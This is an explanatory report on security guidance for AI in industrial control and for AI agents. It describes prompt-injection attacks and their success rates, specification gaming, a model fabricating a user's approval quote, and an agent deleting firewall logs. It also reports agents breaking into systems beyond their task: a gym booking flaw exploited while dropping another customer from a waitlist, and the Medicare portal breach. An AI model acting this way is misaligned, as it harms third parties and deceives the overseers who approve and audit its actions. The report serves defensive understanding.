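Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must approve what an AI system proposes before it takes effect. This is straightforward for a system that only makes recommendations, because they can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes. The agencies are more cautious about AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They want such a system to stop for human approval under certain conditions, such as when a reading crosses a safety limit or conflicts with another sensor's.

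Nobody can approve each step of a fast control loop. In practice, a person would have to approve a range in advance, and ordinary software would keep the AI within it. Slower decisions leave time for review, but a planner who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row may not read the next one carefully. The operator could ask planners to note one piece of independent evidence with each approval, though this would take up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

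The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, but give no figures, since these depend on the process. Suppose a model sets the speed of a pump to save electricity while keeping a tank between 500 and 900 millimetres full. The plant's ordinary controller could take over if any of these things happened:

- the level left that range
- the model's forecast of the level was wrong by more than 50 millimetres for five minutes
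- no instruction arrived from the model for ten seconds

The rules for switching from the AI to the ordinary controller should be in that controller, so that they still work if the AI crashes. At least one of them should also depend on a separate device, such as a float switch, in case an attacker has falsified the level reading. Tight thresholds detect problems early but switch the plant back and forth between the AI and the controller, which can itself disturb the process, so an engineer should decide when the AI may take over again.

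Returning to manual control is harder than returning to conventional automation. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (reported in The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Operators that can't do this should be slow to remove the conventional automation that a model replaces.

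Monitoring can use simple rules as well as learned models. The zero-trust guide warns that a detector trained on normal behaviour has to see every mode of operation during training. In SWaT, for example, the backup pump later entered a state that had not occurred during the training week. Engineers can instead specify which behaviour is valid, as they do for simple safety systems, and raise an alarm at anything else.

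The agencies also want logs to identify AI systems separately from people and other machines. After an accident, investigators could then tell whether a model or an engineer closed a valve. Lee says that too many industrial companies already can't establish the cause of an incident, and he expects AI to make this worse. Dragos found that companies with thorough monitoring of their plants contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that can afford it are probably better prepared in other ways, so the monitoring may not account for the whole difference.

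### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' firmest judgement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can hallucinate.

A test from November 2026 supports the principles. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) asked four language models whether to allow commands to industrial machines. For example, setting a machine to 100 revolutions per minute may be safe when its light curtain, a protective beam, is clear, but unsafe when something has interrupted the beam. The researchers wrote 15 pairs of cases in which the same command needed opposite answers, and counted a pair as correct only if a model got both cases right.

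No model could reliably tell the two cases apart from the command alone, because the text was identical. Adding the safety rules did not help. When the models also received the machine's current state, they solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. A program that applied the rules solved all 15, which was guaranteed because the same rules had defined the right answers.

The best model also got 48 of 50 individual decisions right. In a plant that handled 100 such commands a day, the same error rate would mean four wrong decisions each day.

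These were small models, and stronger ones would probably do better. But Taukoor and colleagues also point out that even a perfect model couldn't give the right answer to both cases without knowing the state of the machine, and neither could a person. Once a system has the state and the rules, a few lines of ordinary code can make the decision. The code gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can read it. This is a better argument for the agencies' judgement than hallucination, because it still holds if models stop making mistakes.

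A rule-based check works only where somebody has written the rules. A language model might notice a danger that no rule covers, for example from a maintenance note saying a colleague is still inside a tank. An operator could reasonably let a model raise such a warning, as long as the model can't declare a command safe or override a rule.

The agencies do not define "safety decision." Kelley interprets the guidance as making AI an adviser and not a controller, but gives an example in which the two roles can be hard to tell apart. A model at a water plant misreads unusual sensor values and recommends a change that alters the chemical dose. If a tired operator follows the advice, the model has in effect made the decision. The GE Vernova assistant lowers this risk by showing the evidence it retrieved next to its explanation, and it declines questions outside the eight types it can handle. Its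 developers leave the diagnosis of a particular shutdown to engineers.

### Missing standards and unexplained outputs

The agencies acknowledge that most international AI standards suit IT better than OT, but they still recommend three ETSI documents, including TS 104 223, the specification that EN 304 223 was about to replace. AI systems may also fail to meet the strict safety standards that apply to hazardous plants. New standards are being developed. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, cites a committee draft of an international specification of safety requirements for AI-based systems.

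Operators therefore have few established tests to ask for. *ADMITBench* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give in industry, and it separates the recommended action from the diagnosis. This is useful because a model may correctly identify an overheating bearing and then recommend opening a valve that must stay shut. *ADMITBench* cautions, however, that its first release is neither a procurement standard nor a way to approve a system for use.

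The agencies also suggest that operators ask for AI outputs that document how the system reached its decision, but they call it "an open question" whether the available explanation techniques are adequate for OT. An explanation that sounds right can be worse than none, as when Klymenko's language models produced confident explanations that named the wrong cause of an incident. For now, an operator who has to justify decisions to a regulator may be better off with a simpler model that an engineer can inspect.

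The principles are voluntary. The nine agencies make dozens of recommendations, many of which begin with words like "consider" or "explore", so operators can't certify that they meet them, and it would be hard to prove that anyone had followed them. Unlike the British code, the principles don't distinguish between "shall" and "should", so an operator that can afford only three measures gets little help in choosing.

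Security companies welcomed the guidance, but some of them had helped to write it. SecureWorld's *NSA, CISA Guidance Demands a Secure-by-Design Approach for AI in OT* quotes Fortinet, a contributor, as calling it "much-needed". Darktrace also contributed, and its Marcus Fowler praised the guidance's focus on anomaly detection, which Darktrace sells. Apart from BP, all the companies that the agencies thank by name sell security or networking products. The list includes no major maker of plant controllers and none of the best-known developers of language models, although these two groups would have to meet most of the six demands. Several of those developers had contributed to the 2023 guidelines.

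Others doubted that plants were ready. In Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, Rob Demain of the British security firm e2e-assure said of AI that companies were "far from being able to secure it in IT, let alone OT", although few industrial sites had adopted much AI by then. A contributor to *Ensuring AI is Working For You ... Securely*, a collection of industry reactions, argued that attackers will exploit AI systems however well operators follow the principles, so companies should prepare for a breach. The agencies partly agree. They call incidents inevitable and want operators to cover attacks on AI and AI failures in their emergency plans.

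### Can a small utility make these demands?

The agencies write as if operators could negotiate contract terms with vendors. As with the ETSI standard, this is more realistic for a large power company than for a small water utility. If a utility that serves 5,000 people asks for six special clauses, the vendor's legal fees may exceed the value of the sale, and the vendor can offer its standard contract instead.

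It may also lack the staff to use what it gets. Floris Dankaart of the security consultancy NCC Group told Robb that skill gaps in OT teams, especially in AI, would be a major challenge. A utility with one technician, who also has other duties, can make little use of an SBOM with 400 entries. Before the guidance appeared, CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, had concluded that differences in resources have a major effect on how infrastructure providers manage AI risks. It called for giving poorer providers more help, including money, data and trained staff.

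Some utilities have more basic problems. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems. A push architecture depends on a boundary between the plant and the outside world, which these utilities would have to build before they could use one.

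John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, thinks such advice often ignores what old plants are like. He was responding to a later document, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, but the criticism applies here too. Strand called the coalition's recommendations great advice that the industry needed 15 or 20 years ago. Some old systems can't easily be replaced, or even isolated, without disrupting the service they run, and he wants standards to offer a realistic path for improving them. The zero-trust guide presents purchasing as the gradual way out, since newer equipment can support logging, secure communication and proper logins, but this is slow because plants keep their equipment for so long. The guide also acknowledges that SBOMs rarely exist for older products, and suggests judging the vendor by how it handles vulnerabilities instead.

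Small utilities can improve their position with vendors in a few ways. If 200 of a vendor's 1,000 customers present the same contract through a trade association, the vendor risks losing a fifth of its customers and has only one text to negotiate. A small utility can also ask for whatever terms the vendor has already given a large one, which is a small concession for the vendor. Even on its own, it can refuse a product that stops working without an internet connection. It can also keep its fixed alarms and do without the AI, which the agencies would accept if those alarms meet its needs.

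Public money is the other possibility. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in November 2026, after holding four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. According to The IT Nerd, the recommendations include better cybersecurity funding for operators that lack resources. A grant could pay for a data diode or a shared security engineer, but it would not oblige a vendor to disclose whose model is in its software.

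## The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

The December 2025 principles mostly concern equipment inside the plant. Operators tend to use AI agents first in the surrounding offices, where the agents read email, place orders and install software. Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries covered agents separately in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that develop, sell or use agents based on language models, including operators of critical infrastructure. Its main advice is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

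### What an agent adds to a language model

A language model on its own only produces text. If a water utility asks one how to arrange a pump repair, it replies with advice and a person does the rest. An agent built on the same model could look up the pump's service history, choose a contractor, send an email and enter a work order. It may also create further agents to handle parts of the job. For this it needs four things that the model lacks, and an attacker can exploit each of them:

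- Tools are the programs that the agent can run, such as the email and ordering systems. Someone who takes over a tool can send false results or new instructions back to the agent.
- Memory holds notes from earlier steps and tasks. A false note may still affect the agent's decisions weeks later.
- Outside data include emails, web pages and documents, many of them written by strangers.
- Privileges are the permissions of the agent's account. They determine how much damage it can do, whether through error or under someone else's control.

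Prompt injection becomes more dangerous with each addition. The model receives the utility's request and the contractor's email as a single text, and it cannot always tell instructions from information. A chatbot misled by an instruction in the email gives a bad answer, but an agent may carry the instruction out. In the agencies' example, a phishing email causes an inbox-monitoring agent to download malware.

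### A trusted agent that works for the wrong person

The agencies sort the risks into five kinds: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They illustrate privilege risks with a company that uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. The attack develops in five steps:

1. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, at the start.
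2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop questioning it.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. Nobody had guarded it closely, because it seemed to pose little risk.
4. Through the tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly.
5. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so no alert goes off and the company is slow to notice.

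Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a term older than language models. It describes a program that has real authority but mistakes whom it is acting for. Every check in the example succeeds. The payment system confirms that the agent may approve payments, but no system checks whether the person behind the request may do so.

One remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the requester have the right to take it. If the agent can approve orders of up to $500,000 but a clerk can approve only up to $5,000, an $80,000 order that the clerk sends through the agent should fail. The agencies want a central system to make such checks on every request. But the rule doesn't stop a payment instruction hidden in a supplier's email when the finance director is using the agent, because the director has the right to approve the payment. For that case, the company needs a separate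 confirmation that the email can't influence.

Attackers can also steal an agent's identity. Agents log in to other systems with secret keys, and some companies let several agents share one key that never expires. An attacker with that key can pose as any of them, and investigators can't tell from the logs which agent was involved. The agencies therefore recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and credentials that expire when the job is done.

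Design and configuration risks often come from checks that go out of date. The agencies describe a customer support agent that uses another company's scheduling component. The agent's owner gives the component broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on that approval. If an attacker takes over the component, the agent still lets it manage customer accounts. The billing and refund agents run in the same poorly segmented environment, so the attacker can reach them too. An electricity supplier with a similar support desk could lose customer data and money this way, even if the attack never reached the grid.

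### Harmless requests and unwanted shortcuts

The example for behaviour risks is an agent that installs software patches and can write to almost any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs." The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs.

Firewall logs record which computers connected to the network and when, so deleting them destroys evidence of a break-in. A utility that lost them might never learn whether an intruder had moved from the office network to the plant network. The request still looks harmless because deleting old files is routine maintenance.

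The agent followed its instructions, but the company had wrongly let it delete files unrelated to patching and take orders from someone outside the privileged IT group. The failure is as much a privilege problem as a behaviour problem, so the five categories overlap. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and running agents where they cannot write to logs. The second measure is stronger because it still works if the agent or the approver misinterprets the request.

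An agent can also cause harm without a malicious request. If someone tells it to keep a server running as much as possible, it might switch off security updates because they require a restart. This is called specification gaming, where an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose.

A small real case followed in August 2026. Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked an agent, OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him a place in a popular morning gym class. Sharma (2026) reports in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, citing the broadcaster ABC, that the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. Without being asked, it also removed another customer from a waiting list. Demir (2026) reports in *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden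 sildi* that this customer had been ahead of Andrew. The agent said it had been testing its capabilities and could not put the customer back.

The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice linking the incident to specification gaming. It repeated its advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but booking a gym class is already a low-risk task. The harm came from the agent's method and fell on a stranger. The agency also advised having a person review what an agent does, particularly when it deals with other companies' services or other users, which fits the case better. It told organisations with online services to expect agents that find and exploit flaws quickly. This applies even to a utility that has no agents of its own, because its customers may use agents on its website.

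### Failures that spread between agents

Structural risks arise when several agents depend on each other. In the agencies' example, one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the work. A small fault makes the agents plan the same task repeatedly, until the system runs short of computing resources. Some steps then fail, an agent fills the gap with invented information, and the next agent accepts it as true. While the system is degraded, one agent selects a malicious tool, which passes harmful instructions to the others.

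Small errors add up even without an attacker. If each step of a ten-step task is right 99% of the time and nobody checks the results, the whole task is right only about 90% of the time.

Agents also choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and they more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a malicious tool with a name similar to a legitimate tool's. The agencies recommend a fixed list of approved tools and plainly worded descriptions.

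The fifth kind of risk, accountability, concerns what happens after something goes wrong. Suppose a contractor is paid twice because a retrieval agent fetched an old invoice, a planning agent treated it as unpaid, and a payment agent paid it as instructed. Investigators have to reconstruct the error from separate logs, which may be huge and repetitive. They may also be unable to reproduce it, since an agent can respond differently to the same prompt. The agencies want companies to decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's mistakes.

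### How often prompt injection succeeds

Researchers have used competitions to measure how often agents follow injected instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found success rates near 100% across a range of models and settings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, the participant had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

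The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures probably overstate the danger of a single attempt, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess.

But a real attacker can try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another test of Opus 4.5, in which the security firm Gray Swan used especially strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The actual figure of 63% suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others.

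Newer models resist known attacks better. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 has since replaced. The safeguards in the table are extra software that inspects incoming data for hidden instructions. In the browser test, they also include a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Without these safeguards | With them |
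|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected from competitions, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% success | Not reported |
| Coding, attacker trained on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 38 of 40 scenarios broken | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 per scenario | 2 of 14 broken | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 per scenario | 10 of 110 broken | 0 of 110 |

On the first test, the best rival model had a rate of 9.2%, and most rivals were between 24% and 53%. The browser result is also good, but the attacks had been developed against an older Claude model and not adapted to this one. In the coding test, the attacker had trained on the test's own scenarios and succeeded in almost all of them. Anthropic considers that this attacker had far greater advantages than a real one would. All of its successes were against an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when Anthropic's filters detect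 a possible hacking request. This doesn't help customers much, since they can't choose which of the two models answers.

Attack success depends heavily on the attacker. VentureBeat reports that, in results from February 2026, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, while attackers allowed 200 attempts on a screen-operating agent succeeded 78.6% of the time. By September, coding was the weak point and screen operation was one of the stronger areas. Both the models and the attackers had changed, so a utility shouldn't assume that a low attack success rate will last.

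According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding them.

### Tasks for providers and tasks for operators

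The agencies list more than 100 practices, arranged by stage. They address the design practices to developers, the development practices to developers and vendors, and the practices for the last two stages to vendors and operators. The table groups developers and vendors as providers and gives the main tasks for providers and operators.

| Stage | The AI provider | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Gives each agent its own identity and minimal permissions; builds in points where a person can approve, interrupt or reverse its work | Looks for these features before buying |
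| Development | Tests the agent under attack in an isolated environment; filters its inputs; logs its actions by default; restricts it to approved tools | Compares products on these points and consults the SBOM |
| Deployment | Supplies defaults that make the agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain | Works out how an attacker might use the agent; starts with little access; sets explicit prohibitions; isolates high-risk agents |
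| Operation | Makes sure the product supports the operator's controls | Monitors the agent; approves high-impact actions; issues temporary credentials; tests whether the agent can get round its safeguards |

Providers have most of the work before the sale, and operators, who control what the agent can access, have most of it afterwards. The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its outputs, and to compare reports from several independent monitoring systems. A small utility could not do all this, and the agencies don't rank the practices they recommend. Limiting the agent's permissions is probably the best place to start, because it requires no AI expertise and reduces the harm from all five kinds of risk.

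The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve moderately risky actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents is weaker protection than it seems, because one hidden instruction may fool them all. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that worked on the most resistant model also worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. Two agents running on the same model are presumably even more likely to be fooled by the same attack.

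Operators also need to protect the human approval process from the agent. Anthropic found a case among its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 in which the model needed a user's explicit permission before a destructive operation and made up a quotation from the user giving it. Anthropic detected attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, so this is rare. Still, an operator should collect approvals through a separate system that the agent can't write to, such as a prompt on the supervisor's phone.

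### Can agents be kept to low-risk tasks?

The agencies begin by reporting that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". On the same page, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent could work in critical infrastructure and still do only low-risk tasks, such as formatting shift reports at a power company. But if agents did only that kind of work, much of the later advice would be unnecessary, such as using temporary credentials for privileged actions and having a human approve high-stakes decisions.

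The best way to reconcile the two is to treat the restriction as a starting point. The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, as the operator gains experience. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise describes expanding autonomy only as security controls mature. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to keep adopting AI for cyber defence, beginning with lower-risk uses. However, a defensive agent has to read sensitive security logs from the first day to be useful.

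The agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, which is a good reason for caution. Another is that the harm from an error depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose a utility's agent reads 20 messages a year that contain hidden instructions, and 1% of them work, or one every five years on average. If the agent can only draft replies, a successful attack might waste an hour of someone's time. If it can approve a payment of $2 million, the expected loss is as much as $400,000 a year. The coding test suggests that the 1% success rate could rise sharply if an attacker studied that particular agent.

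The rule is nevertheless hard to apply. The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't say where low risk ends. Tasks can also be riskier than they look. For example, a calendar assistant can read every meeting, including the ones that set the dates of plant outages. Much of an agent's value comes from its access to other systems, so under a strict reading many companies could use little more than a chatbot. A defensive agent that waits for human approval at every step may also be too slow to stop an attack.

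Little is known about how utilities use AI agents. Neither CISA's announcement nor the guidance names an infrastructure company that uses them, and there seem to be no published figures for the sector. PYMNTS's *Trust Issues Keep Firms Cautious About Agentic AI Rollouts* covers companies in general and reports that many keep agents in internal pilots or in roles where people approve the output before it is used. GE Vernova went further and dropped the planning agent from its turbine assistant.

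Restricting an agent's permissions would be more practical for a utility than sorting its tasks into risky and safe ones. Before connecting an agent to a system, staff can ask what the worst use of that access would be and whether they could undo it. For example, an agent that arranges pump repairs could read service records and draft work orders, since a person can discard a bad draft. It would have no permission to pay contractors, delete records or send anything to the plant. The agencies' closing advice supports this approach, since they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and tests mature.

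## The Medicare portal breach and the October 2026 practices on AI incidents

An operator that limits its own AI agents is still exposed to agents that other organisations run. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Limits on Services Australia's own AI tools would not have prevented this. The agency received its first notice 83 days later, by email.

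### What the agent did

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is the fullest account, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released the documents in parliament on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Early on Friday 19 June, Australian time, it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

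OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It said its review had found "no evidence" that the agent saw patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access. In *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Hollingworth (2026) also reported possible breaches of three other government systems.

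The breach was unlikely to interrupt health care because a statistics portal isn't used to treat patients or pay claims. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta reported similar incidents that summer (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026).

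### Why notice took months

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its security team confirms the flaw | 88 |
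| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| By 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Like the detectors at SWaT, such a search can produce many false alarms even at a low error rate. If a review of two billion runs wrongly flagged one in a million, staff would have 2,000 false leads to read. The first 54 days are therefore easier to excuse than the next 29, when OpenAI knew about the breach and Services Australia did not. The company needed some time to work out what the agent had done, but meanwhile anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

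OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 on a Thursday morning to an address where the public can report security problems. Nobody at Services Australia noticed it until a daily inbox check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later.

The email's wording may have added to the delay. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled the email as a vulnerability report. Staff began checking whether the flaw was real, and on Monday the head of information security told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". But OpenAI had also written that a model had already used the flaw to read files, which meant that a breach had occurred. If OpenAI had called it a breach and also contacted the National Cyber Security Coordinator, senior officials would probably have learned of it sooner than nine days after the email.

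### Australia's response

Hollingworth reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Kobie (2026) quotes Albanese in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Government staff had privately worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

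The government set up a taskforce and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. It also plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, and Information Age describes the breach as a further reason for the law.

A deadline for notifying victims would be an obvious provision in such a law, but it would have solved only part of the problem. A pending US rule would give infrastructure operators 72 hours to report serious incidents. If OpenAI had been required to tell Services Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That requirement would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. If the 72 hours had started with the breach itself, the deadline would have passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

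A deadline that starts on discovery also gives companies a reason not to look hard for breaches. To avoid this, Australia could require developers to check the records of any agent with internet access within, say, a week of each run. Under that rule and the 72-hour limit, Services Australia would have received notice by 29 June if the check had caught the breach. The law would also have to be enforceable against developers whose staff and computers are mostly abroad.

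### Ten practices for developers

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives advice on incidents of this kind. In the December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners had addressed AI providers mainly through the operators who buy their products. The new practices are written directly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

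The ten practices are voluntary and follow the stages of an incident: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several deal with containing and monitoring agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly.

The NSA recommends the practices to a wider audience, "all organizations utilizing SI". A water company that uses an AI office assistant has little need for advice on testing frontier models, but it could borrow the definitions for its own incident plan.

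### What counts as an incident

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures of the organisation running them. These measures may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the organisation nor an adversary directed it. The incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

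A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. It may reveal a weak safeguard before anyone is harmed.

The agencies distinguish a control incident from a cybersecurity incident, a term NIST had already defined. A cybersecurity incident is anything that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or any violation of security policy. The table applies both definitions to the Medicare case and to some hypothetical ones.

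| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent reads non-public files on the Medicare portal | Yes | Yes |
| The same agent tries to get non-public data from the health institute and fails | At least a near-miss | Perhaps |
| An agent pays a criminal because of instructions hidden in an email | No, because an adversary directed it | Yes |
| An agent at a water plant opens a valve that nobody told it to touch | Yes | Not necessarily |
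| A developer stops an agent just before it enters another company's system | Near-miss, or an incident if it had already broken the developer's own rules | Perhaps |

For infrastructure operators, the most important possible control incident the agencies mention is "manipulating physical actuators," such as valves. A control incident can therefore include a flood or a chemical overdose, even if no data leaked. An operator whose incident plan covers only data and networks might have no procedure for such an event.

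The exception for hidden instructions is hard to apply at first, because a developer that has just found its agent inside someone else's system may not know whether instructions on a web page led it there. The victim needs the same warning either way, so the developer should give it before classifying the incident.

The NSA's announcement of the practices gives a narrower definition, in which the agent's actions have "real-world impacts" and fall outside the user's intent. A developer that relied on it might leave out cases where an agent broke the rules but never got beyond the company's own computers. Including these cases makes more sense, since the same behaviour could affect someone outside the company next time.

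Earlier proposals concentrated on much worse events than the Medicare breach. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A lower reporting threshold produces more reports, many of them trivial, but it lets companies learn from small failures.

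### How severe is it?

The agencies say severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. They ask each developer to set its own criteria and scores in advance, and they list severity scores as an area for future work.

Until developers share a scale, they can treat the same event differently. Suppose two companies rate an agent's action and its impact from 1 to 5, and both give the Medicare breach a 4 for the action and a 2 for the impact. The first company multiplies the ratings and gets 8 out of 25, while the second takes the higher rating and gets 4 out of 5. If each company notifies the government of any incident that scores above half of its scale, only the second reports the breach.

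A low impact score is also provisional, because a developer may not know on the day it discovers a breach whether the files included patient records. It would be safer to notify the victim whenever an agent has entered a system without permission, and to use the score for decisions such as whether to wake an executive.

### An incident without an attacker

NIST's older definition doesn't require an attacker, so Services Australia had a cybersecurity incident. But nobody had broken into OpenAI's network or stolen its data, so a plan for responding to break-ins would have had nothing to detect there. The agencies explain the difference by saying that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Rules that require the target to report therefore depend on the organisation that may know least about the incident.

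The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Incident Response* (2026) argues more broadly that traditional response plans break down for autonomous AI. Those plans usually have investigators ask who the attackers were, what they wanted and whether they are still in the system. In the Medicare case, the organisation behind the intrusion identified itself and offered to help. Its records of the agent's run were probably better evidence than anything on the victim's server, but the victim had to ask for them.

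Computer crime laws are also hard to apply here, because they generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and by all accounts no person had decided to enter the portal. OpenAI could still have been careless even if no one committed a crime.

Reporting forms can also hide the difference between an incident caused by an AI agent and an ordinary attack. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA added more detail on attackers' techniques to its incident form in November, taken from a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. A victim could use the catalogue to describe what an agent did, but the report would look like one about an ordinary attack. CISA would also need to know which model was involved and whether anyone had directed it.

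This information affects what to do next. The victim of an attack can block the attackers and look for a stolen password. If an agent acted without anyone directing it to, its developer can stop it at the source. The developer should also check whether other runs of the same model did something similar, because they may have reached organisations that don't know about it.

### Evidence, auditors and executives

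One of the ten practices is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. An incident can go undiscovered if a company deletes its evidence too soon. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the review that finished by 12 August could not have found a breach from 19 June. Victims also need to keep records long enough. A utility that kept server logs for 60 days and received an email about the breach on day 83 would have had no logs from the day it happened, and would have had to rely on the developer's account.

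In a readiness checklist, SANS asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could only say they had found no evidence of it. OpenAI's assurance about patient records was of the second, weaker kind. The assurance may well be right, but OpenAI had an interest in the answer, and Services Australia needed its own evidence to check it.

The agencies also recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had promised the White House to hire auditors. An auditor could have asked OpenAI before June how soon it would notice an agent entering an outside system, and the answer would have revealed the weakness without a breach.

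Johnson reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI leave too much of the testing and incident response to a few obscure research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, when experienced security firms could do it. The Medicare breach called for expertise in both AI behavior and security, because investigators had to understand why an agent with a research task went after non-public files and examine a government server for traces of what it did there.

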